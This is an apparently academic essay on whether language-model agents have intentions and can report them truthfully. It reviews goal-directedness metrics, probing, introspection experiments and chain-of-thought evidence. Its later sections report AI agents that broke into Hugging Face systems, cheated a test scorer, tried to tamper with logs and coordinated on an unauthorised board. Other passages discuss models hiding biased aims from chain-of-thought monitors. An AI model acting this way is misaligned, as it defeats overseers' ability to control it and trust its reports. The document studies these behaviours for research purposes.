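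Coding agents provide better evidence, but Goldstein and Levinstein see complications here too. The user sets the agent's goal, and the agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Its training, its developer's standing instructions and the user's request all shape its behaviour at once, with no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Millière's argument that current training methods give models shallow, prompt-dependent tendencies rather than an ability to deliberate about norms.

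The points about goals and memory are weaker than they look. The man at the pump got his task from an employer, but he still intends to fill the cistern. Someone with severe amnesia can intend to make tea, and then make it. Some AI products also now keep memories between conversations.

The lack of a clear order of priority leads to a stronger objection. We ascribe an intention to someone partly because he keeps working towards the same result when circumstances change. If the pump handle breaks, the poisoner fetches buckets. But a slight change in the wording of a request can make a language model behave very differently. In those cases the wording explains what the model does, and ascribing an intention seems to add nothing to the explanation. The model's training also explains why its output looks purposeful. People constantly write about what they want and how they mean to get it, so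 a system that has learned to continue human writing will produce purposeful text whether or not it has purposes.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. How serious it is depends on how unstable a particular system is. A coding agent that works around an unexpected error and still delivers the program shows something like the persistence expected of an intention. If it abandoned the program because the user had phrased the same request more politely, the objection would succeed. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore want researchers to test whether an agent's plans survive changes of this kind.

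### Mindless machines, role-players and minimal agents

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, asks whether language models have mental states and whether people should describe them as if they did. Those who regard the models as mindless machines answer no to both questions, while those who regard them as mere role-players think such descriptions are useful but not literally true. Shevlin is most sympathetic to the view that language models are minimal cognitive agents, which may have beliefs, desires and intentions but little else.

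People who take the mindless-machine view often say that a language model only predicts the next word. Shevlin replies with David Marr's point, made about vision, that we can describe one system by what it is for, by the procedure it follows, or by the physical parts that carry it out. For example, people detect whether their surroundings are too hot or too cold by comparing signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive nerves, and an anatomist can trace those nerves to the brain. None of these descriptions makes the others false. If a complete account of the procedure ruled out intentions in a machine, a complete account of the brain would rule them out in people.

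Shevlin accepts that the mechanism matters for some mental states. People who report no mental imagery can often still solve puzzles about rotating objects, and we say that they do it without imagery, not that they have another kind of imagery. Shevlin calls concepts like imagery "deep". Nausea is another example, and language models are unlikely to have it. Shevlin classes belief, desire and intention as "shallow" concepts, which we apply based on stable patterns of behaviour. Classing intention as shallow is doubtful, because Block's look-up table would produce the right pattern without planning anything.

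The role-play view builds on a 2023 proposal by Murray Shanahan and colleagues. They recommended thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can talk about what the character wants, as we do at the theatre, without believing that anything has those wants. They were cautious about whether the model itself has mental states, but Shevlin examines a stronger view that denies it has any.

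Shevlin's main objection to that stronger view is that a character's behaviour makes sense because the actor intends to portray that character. If nothing behind the chatbot has intentions, something else must explain why we can predict its behaviour so well. A defender could compare the chatbot to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing after seeing only a fragment of it. The result is often recognisable, although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison suits a model that has only learned to continue text and drifts from one voice to another. It is less convincing for an assistant that keeps the same character while it searches the web, takes in new information and works with other agents.

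This is a good reason to think that a trained assistant has some stable organisation. But training might have produced a steady character without an actor that intends to play it.

To support the idea of minimal agents, Shevlin compares belief with sight. Vertebrates and insects convert light into nerve signals by different mechanisms. Someone who studies only vertebrates will treat their mechanism as essential to vision, but studying all animals requires a broader definition. Similarly, we might look for a feature shared by human beliefs and the corresponding states of language models. Shevlin suggests rating such states on several scales, including how well they respond to evidence and how freely they combine in reasoning. A language model would score well above a chess computer, whose "beliefs" concern only the game.

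This is close to McCarthy's idea that a machine can have some mental qualities and not others. But Shevlin sets aside whether language models are conscious and whether their inner states are really about anything. Someone who thinks an intention requires consciousness, or an inner state that is really about something, could accept the scales and still deny that any language model has intentions.

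### Whose intention would it be?

Someone may ask a chatbot for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, and the same network will produce both. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to interpret this. Each conversation may create a separate agent, in which case Tuesday's agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. Or the model may have one steady aim, such as pleasing the user, which it pursues by writing a poem one day and playing chess the next.

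Almost anything a chatbot does could count as an attempt to please somebody, so the idea that it has a steady aim of pleasing the user needs testing. That idea has to predict some behavior that "wants to win at chess" does not. For instance, a model that wanted to please the user might start to play badly if the user was upset about losing.

The same model can also play opposite parts, which complicates research on detecting deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. To get examples, researchers often put a model in a fictional situation that encourages lying. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether such a model intends to deceive or is only following an instruction to play a liar. They add that, in the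 worst case, the beliefs and goals of current language models may be underdetermined.

One recommended way to find out what a deceptive act depends on is to change the circumstances. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned only that whining gets it outside. It is probably not trying to change its owner's mind if it keeps whining when the owner obviously doesn't believe it.

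Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities but penalised any explicit mention of nationality, and it learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The model might have been following a plan to hide the bias, or it might have been acting out of habit, like the heavily trained rats that kept pressing for spoiled pellets. Smith and colleagues think habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they say further investigation would be needed to find out.

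An intention must belong to something, which could be the model, the character it plays, or a single run, meaning one continuous conversation or task. The model is a fixed set of numbers that produces nothing until someone gives it text. It can play chess as White in one conversation and as Black in another at the same time, so it would be odd to say that the model as a whole intends either side to win. It would make more sense to attribute an aim to the model if the aim appeared in every conversation, whatever the prompt.

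A character can have aims that nothing in the system could carry out. Anthropic once had an instance of its model Claude, nicknamed "Claudius", run a vending machine business in its offices. According to Shevlin, Claudius announced that it would deliver goods to customers while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A shopkeeper in a story might intend this, but the system had no body and could not do it. It is harder to treat a character's aims as fiction when the system has tools to carry them out. An actor who plays a poisoner normally harms nobody, but if he puts real poison in the glass, he harms the victim even though he is in character. Similarly, a company loses its files if an agent deletes them while playing a saboteur.

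An artificial agent comes closest to meeting Bratman's requirements for an intention within a single run, where it can settle on a plan, work out the steps and reject anything that would interfere with it. If the same model pursues something else in another run, that doesn't count against the intention, just as one twin can have an intention that the other lacks. But an aim that disappeared whenever someone reworded a message within the same run would still be a poor candidate for an intention.

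This answer also has a difficulty, because someone can copy the text of a run halfway through and continue both copies, which then share a past but may act differently. People do not divide like this, so we cannot use our ordinary ways of counting intentions to decide whether the original plan now belongs to one agent or two.

### Measuring how fully an agent pursues a goal

Even if we know which run we are asking about, its success may reflect what it can do more than what it is trying to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring how much of its ability an agent uses:

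goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

Each performance is an average over many attempts. Suppose an agent has to build a tall tower from two blocks. It would average 15 cm if it chose blocks at random and 17 cm if it used its abilities fully, and it actually averages 16.5 cm. Its score is its 1.5 cm gain over chance divided by the possible gain of 2 cm, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as its abilities allow, even if they are limited, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

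The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent. An agent trying to build the tallest tower therefore had to measure each block several times. Everitt and colleagues also tested each model on measuring a block as a separate task. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured as carefully during the larger task. In other tasks, the agent had to divide the blocks between two towers of nearly equal height. In some cases, the program also changed some of the agent's actions at random and interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia.

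Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built with the wrong blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Models performed somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

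The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks. This is some evidence against the charge of instability, because it suggests that a model has a fairly steady tendency to pursue the goals it is given. But the score measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may also have trained a model to finish quickly or keep its answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another aim.

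A high score would not show that an agent has intentions. A simple program that always finds the shortest route through a maze would score 1 on that task. A careless builder may score badly even though he intends to build a good tower.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, the oldest being GPT-3.5 Turbo. They left out models that reason at length before they act, because those models often invented the environment's replies. Developers have since released much stronger models, including many that reason this way, so the scores do not describe today's agents. Researchers can still apply the formula to newer models.

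### Comparing an agent's moves with its inner map

An agent may also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared what an agent did with what it seemed to represent. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, had to move through grids of squares towards a goal. It received the whole grid as text before each move, so it did not have to remember or explore anything.

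The model chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. But when Arghal and colleagues rotated a grid, reflected it or swapped the start and the goal, they found no significant difference in its performance. The model was apparently responding to the parts of the layout that affected the task rather than to incidental features such as the grid's orientation.

Arghal and colleagues also put a key in some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and then reached the goal. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts. In these grids, 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in video games. An observer who saw only the grids with doors might have thought that the model went to the key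 purely as a means to the goal.

To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a second program, called a probe, to identify what was on each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was correct about 70 per cent of the time. It located the model and the goal less precisely in larger grids, but its estimates were still less than two squares off on average. Arghal and colleagues then asked which moves would have been best if the probe's map had been correct.

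| Width of grid in squares | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the probe's map | Wrong moves that were best on the probe's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column suggests that many of the model's mistakes were sensible moves given a blurred picture of the grid. Similarly, a man who turns the wrong tap because he misread its label may still be pursuing his aim sensibly. But the probe's map explains all the moves together slightly less well than the real grid does. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by letting the map include several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as sensible. Since the model has only four directions to choose from, some wrong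 moves would fit a blurred map by chance.

The study also looked for plans. The best probe predicted the model's next move 41.5 per cent of the time from activity just before the chain of thought, the text the model writes while working towards an action, and 66.5 per cent of the time from activity afterwards. Using the earlier activity, the probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard, since routes often continue in the same direction, but the result suggests that the model represented something about its route before it wrote any reasoning.

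A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When Arghal and colleagues directly altered the model's internal activity, its choice of move changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They concluded that they had not yet shown that the representations cause the moves. GPT-OSS-20B is also much less capable than the leading models of 2026, so the study is more useful as an example of the method than as a description of current agents.

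### The search for intentions inside the model

For a realist, a model must have something inside it that functions as an intention, not just a map and a predictable route. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) summarises a study in which the philosopher Iwan Williams used Bratman's account to look for such a state. Williams asked whether an inner state functions to make the world match its content, can concern a later time, and can leave the details open. The state should also involve commitment, so that it resists reconsideration and fits with other intentions, and should have a central role in planning.

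Williams considered two candidates for intentions in a language model. The first is a function vector, which can induce a model to perform a task. A model can often continue a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as words followed by their opposites. To make a function vector, researchers identified the parts of the network that contributed most to this ability, averaged their outputs over many examples, and added the averages together. The second is an output feature, a pattern of activity that directly affects how likely the model is to write a particular word. Researchers have found output features for the final word of a rhyming couplet.

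Both candidates did well on three of the criteria. They can represent a task or an outcome without specifying every detail, can concern words at least ten places ahead, and plausibly have the function of bringing about what they represent. The evidence for commitment and planning was weaker. A model that has settled on "hat" as its rhyme may still be influenced by "cat" as it writes the rest of the line. Williams concluded that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours. The underlying experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models might give a different result.

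Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep alternatives in mind. Someone who intends to catch a train may walk to the station along a bus route in case the trains are not running. The fallback affects how she carries out her plan, but she is still committed to the train. "Cat" might be a similar fallback. Researchers could make "hat" unusable and see whether the model switches smoothly to "cat". They could also check whether the influence of "cat" fades when nothing threatens the original rhyme, as we would expect if it were only a fallback.

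Friedman and Duede think the same difficulty affects any attempt to identify a mental state by inner evidence alone. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Either attitude can lead her to act the same way in court, so we can tell them apart only by seeing what she does elsewhere or when the stakes change. A probe that finds a representation of "the client is innocent" would not show which attitude the representation belonged to. Friedman and Duede therefore recommend observing a language model under different instructions, with different tools, and with more or less of the earlier conversation available.

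They support this with research on electric fish, which find objects in the dark by producing an electric field. Scientists had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. The researchers realised only when they watched the fish catching prey that these signals mostly came from other fish, and that prey produced much narrower ones. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

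Goldstein and Levinstein expect that realists will find it easier than interpretationists to settle whether language models have beliefs and desires, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. Friedman and Duede give good reason to doubt that inspection will be enough, since researchers need to know what a state does in varied circumstances before they can call it an intention. But a realist can accept this as a point about evidence, because the filtering mechanism in the fish existed before scientists found it, even though they had to watch the fish hunting to find it.

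## Whether artificial agents can be believed about their own intentions

Unlike an electric fish, a language model can answer questions about its behaviour. If a coding agent writes that it deleted a file to free up disk space, its user will probably accept this, as people usually accept what others say about their reasons. But the agent might have written the same sentence whatever led it to delete the file. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people explaining their motives. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that such writing shows a model how to act as if it can examine its own mind, whether or not it can.

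Developers also train models in how to speak about themselves. A model may correctly call itself a neural network because its training included that statement, without having inspected anything. Such training can also change what a model claims to notice. Lindsey asked several Claude models whether they could detect an artificial disturbance in their processing. When there was none, the standard versions almost never claimed to detect one, but some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests often did. So a model's denial that it has aims of its own may only reflect how its developers taught it to answer.

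### What an outsider could not tell

Researchers compare a model's reports about itself with what an outsider could work out. A model has privileged access to a fact about itself only if it reports the fact better than an equally informed outside observer could. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) take the outsider to be a stronger model that has the first model's training data and receives the same question. A model that says it is bad at three-digit multiplication may be introspecting, but if its training included many corrections to its answers, another model could draw the same conclusion from them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed the same kind of comparison for people.

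Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add the condition that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She correctly says that she has a fever, and the fever is part of what caused her to say so. By this standard she isn't introspecting, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer just as easily and reliably.

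As with people, privileged access does not guarantee reliability. A model could judge its own intentions more accurately than any outsider and still be wrong most of the time. It could also be right 99 times in 100 when outsiders are just as accurate.

### Models that predict their own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict features of their own answers. For example, a model had to predict the second character of its reply if asked to continue a list of animals. It could not write out any reasoning first. Before special training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer.

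Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same examples. They tested all the models on kinds of prompts absent from the training data.

| Model making the prediction | Correct about Llama 70B | Correct about GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so greater capability alone does not explain the difference. More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving at 35.2 per cent. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it what had changed. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of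 the time.

The advantage disappeared on harder questions. Models did no better than the most common guess at predicting the main character's name in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict if it would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?" Of all these questions, this one comes closest to asking why a model acts as it does. Llama was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time.

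Binder and colleagues suggest that a model succeeds on short answers by silently working out what it would say and then reading off the second character. If so, the model is more like Moran's dinner guest, who answers by deciding, than like someone who detects a standing fact about themselves.

### A model and its twin

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so a model more like Llama might have predicted its behavior better than GPT-4o did. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this with 21 openly available models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Some of the models had the same design and training but different random starting values.

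Researchers can measure directly which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, and they can also ask the model which is better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues tested this on 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed to some extent, and ran a similar test on predicting the next word. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities more closely the more alike the two models were, but the researchers found no further advantage when a model's answers were compared with its own probabilities.

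Ludwig had many thoughts that his imagined twin knew little about, but these models showed no such private knowledge, at least about grammar. The result offers another explanation of the finding by Binder and colleagues, though it does not directly contradict them, since they had trained their models to predict themselves. A near copy of Llama might predict Llama well by working out what it would say itself, without any access to Llama's internal states.

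The other study led by Siyuan Song tested whether models could report their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their choice of words is. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had described a model that appeared to report this setting correctly from a sentence it had written, and they treated this as a simple kind of introspection. Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (video game creatures). Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. They were no more accurate about their own temperature than about one another's, and none did better than chance.

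This shows that a model can seem to report on its inner workings when it is only judging its own prose. But temperature is an unfair test of self-knowledge in general. The program that picks the words applies it after the network has calculated their probabilities, so there may have been nothing inside the network to detect.

Preferences instilled by training are closer to motives. In an experiment that Lindsey summarises, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices by giving each feature of an option a randomly generated weight. The models could state these weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training made them more accurate. Because the weights were random, the models could not have learned them from human writing about what people usually prefer.

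This resembles the experiment in which people said how much they cared about each feature of a home, and it is the best evidence so far that a model can report what its choices depend on. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note a limit that Plunkett and colleagues had acknowledged: the models may have stored facts about themselves during training, rather than observed what was influencing their choices as they made them.

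### Disowning a word

Lindsey tested whether directly changing a model's inner state would also change its reports. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when he asked it about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words. He used the difference as a rough representation of the concept, and could add it to the activations while the model was doing something else.

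Lindsey told the models that he might plant a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. He counted a success only if the model reported the disturbance before naming the concept, so that it could not have inferred the concept from its own words. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. In one failed trial, after Lindsey planted "ocean", it denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to notice anything. Planting a concept also did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

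A user of a language model can sometimes write part of its reply, and the model then continues the conversation as if it had written those words. Lindsey used this in another experiment. He showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. He then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The answer was usually that it was an accident.

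A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely reply, or by consulting some trace of what it had been about to say. To find out which, Lindsey repeated the test but planted the concept of bread in the model's activations as it read the sentence, before the false reply. Opus 4.1 then often said that it had meant to say "bread" and made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind.

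Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Planting a different word did not have the same effect, so interference alone does not explain the result. Planting "bread" after the false reply did not have the effect either. The effect was strongest slightly more than halfway through the network, whereas the models detected planted thoughts best about two-thirds of the way through, which suggests that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other models a smaller one.

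In Anscombe's terms, a model that calls the word an accident refuses the question "Why?", and one that accepts the word gives a reason. Lindsey could change which response a model gave by altering an earlier internal state without changing the text, so the response depended partly on something a reader of the conversation could not see. In the choice blindness experiments, people often accepted a swapped photograph as their own choice, although the experimenters had not altered their brains to make it seem so.

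It is less clear that the inner state was an intention. The planted pattern may only have made "bread" seem a natural thing to say, and being ready to say a word involves none of the commitment that Bratman described. The experiment also shows how such a report can go wrong. The model claimed as its own a word it had never chosen and gave a false reason for it, though sincerely, if a model can be sincere.

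### Noticing that something is wrong

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model must have privileged access, so that its report draws on its inner states and not only on the text in front of it. It must also represent those states *as* its own, which they call second-order computation. Any program uses the values in its memory, but some can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. An alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number gets too high would often be right, but it would not represent anything about its own thinking.

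Singh and colleagues argue that some experiments fail the first condition. Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about right and wrong into two groups by a model's own activations, and found that the model could learn from examples which group a new sentence belonged to. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that saw only the words of each sentence, and it did at least as well. When they defined the groups in a way that didn't follow the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the larger group.

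Lindsey's planted thoughts meet the first condition, because only the activations differ between trials. But in his experiment, only the trials with a planted thought had anything odd about them. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain subject. They could not test Lindsey's Claude models, so they used openly available ones.

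Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also often reported a planted thought in these new trials. When the possible answers included a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They argue that current evidence is not enough to show that language models monitor their own states, but do not claim to have shown that models lack this ability.

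The new trials are a hard test because a prompt about an obsession really does change a model's inner state. A person who could not stop thinking about bread might notice this correctly and still be wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor could miss the source of a thought. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that these models detect tampering than against the claim that they detect anything about themselves.

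*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model may need little insight into itself to report correctly on its own state. The researchers disturbed a model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it to identify that sentence. The final version of the model, OLMo 3 32B, was right 89.6 per cent of the time under the best conditions, but only 37.7 per cent when the disturbance entered at a slightly later layer. A simple classifier reading the model's activations was right 99.1 per cent of the time. Even on an untrained network with random values, the classifier was right 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. The disturbance is easy to detect from the activations, so a model does not need a wider view of its own workings to find it.

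A model that could control its inner states at will might hide an intention from researchers who look for it there. In one of Lindsey's experiments, models represented a word more strongly when he told them to think about it than when he told them not to. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) had four models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score, without telling them what it measured or what to think about. A classifier produced the score by reading the model's activations for a feature such as how positive the sentence seemed.

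In 45 of 120 comparisons, the activations or the model's judgements of the sentence shifted in the rewarded direction more than chance would explain. But all the shifts were small, and they varied between models and subjects. In one set of results, the sentence came to seem more positive over the 50 turns whether the score rewarded this, punished it or was random. These models had little control over their inner states when nobody told them what to change, though more capable models might have more.

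### The chain of thought as testimony

An agent's chain of thought looks like a better guide to its intentions than an answer it gives afterwards, because the agent writes it before acting. It also becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect what the model does next. If an agent writes that it will change a test to make its program pass, and then changes the test, we have good evidence of its aim. With a person, we would have to guess at the inner speech that came before the act.

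Reasoning models also seem to have less control over the content of their chains of thought than over that of their final answers, according to a study by Chen Yueh-Han and others that Aoki and colleagues cite. A chain of thought is therefore somewhat like an overheard remark, which deserves more credit than a statement prepared for us.

But the written steps can leave out what determined the model's choice, because much of the computation never appears in the text. The small model that had to cross a grid, for instance, represented part of its route before it wrote any reasoning. Its written reasoning might have worked out the route, or partly explained one that the network had already found. A model can also write down a good intention and not act on it, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did when building towers.

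Training can make the omission worse, because a model penalised for mentioning a bad aim in its chain of thought might stop mentioning the aim and keep pursuing it, much as the model that summarised loan applications kept its bias without naming it. A chain of thought is therefore much stronger evidence that an agent has the aims it mentions than that it lacks the ones it doesn't. If an agent writes that it wants to cheat, it probably does, but an agent may also cheat without ever mentioning it.

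### Why the agents broke in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

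Part of the evidence was the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had set them cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, says that within four hours the agents found a way of cheating that worked on every problem. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. A wish for the answers alone does not explain why they put so much work into the scorer, but a wish to understand it does.

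About 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and the investigators could also read chains of thought. The agents wrote the messages for one another, so the messages are more like what the pumper says to his accomplice than what he tells a policeman. But an agent might still have written a message to persuade the others rather than to tell them what it intended.

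The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They had not noticed the model lying, but wrote that they were "not confident we would have detected it". Hjalmar Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the main problem with the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had also limited the investigation to the week of the attack.

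The words "seemed" and "mainly" are therefore important in the judgement, because about 700 agents took part and they need not all have had the same aim. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate and hack* that one agent handed out hundreds of assignments and that others passed work on. Of 30 agents whose records were sampled, nine had received tasks that led back to it. Such an agent, if asked why it was doing its part, might have answered, like the pumper, that it was only doing its job. Mother Jones describes an agent whose chain of thought included the line "We should obey collective". The agent tried to delay, then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task.

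The investigators could reach this judgement without assuming that the agents had privileged access to their motives. They could treat what the agents wrote as further behaviour, as Dennett would, and look for the aim that best explained all of it. They could have tested their conclusion by giving similar agents the answers and checking whether those agents still tried to understand the scorer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists other questions that METR wants future investigators to examine, including whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances and whether particular training had encouraged its behaviour.

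### Which kinds of authority could a model have?

A reliable inner monitor would give a model authority. Lindsey's experiments suggest that some models have something like this for certain states, but a monitor that detects one planted thought in five would not justify a general presumption that the model is right about itself. Nobody has shown that any model can monitor a long-term aim.

Carruthers's account fits language models more easily, because a model can certainly interpret what it has written. But a model's developer can read its chain of thought, so the model lacks much of the advantage people get from inner speech. If the model knows its aims only by interpreting what it has written, a careful person who reads the same text may know them just as well.

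Davidson's argument would give a model some authority over what its words mean, if the model counts as a speaker. But like the man at the pump, a model could know what "I did not mean to delete your files" means and still be wrong about what it intended. Bar-On's account would not help us tell whether a model's "I intend to fix this" expresses a real intention.

Anscombe's shopping list example seems more promising. If a coding agent's plan says to run the tests and the agent forgets, the mistake is in what it did, not in the plan. Its statement of what it will do can be right because the agent acts on it, even if the agent cannot inspect any of its activations. This supports trusting a model about its immediate next steps if it usually follows its plans, but not about why it acted an hour ago or about an aim that never appeared in the plan.

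### Holding an agent to its word

McGeer's speaker makes her statement true by keeping to it. An agent could do something similar within a single run, where its earlier words remain in the text it works from. If it has written that it will not touch a company's customer records, it will read that sentence again each time it considers what to do next. Its user can test whether the agent keeps to this statement by making the records useful for the task.

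An agent's statement of intention will not bind a later run that never receives it. A program could copy the statement into the new run, but the agent might then follow it only as an instruction, just as it would if the user had written it. To find out whether an agent gives special weight to its own statements, researchers could attribute the same statement to the user in some runs and to the agent in others, and compare how often the agent keeps to it.

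Testers would also have to check how the agent handles promises it never made. Anyone who can write part of a model's reply can insert a commitment into it, and could easily control an agent that kept every commitment inserted this way. Lindsey's test suggests that some models can sometimes disown words they did not choose, though he also showed how to make them accept such words as their own.

A user could instead rely on a separate program that compares each action with the agent's stated plan and blocks any action that does not fit. The user could then believe the agent when it said what it would do, but only because the program would stop it from doing anything else.
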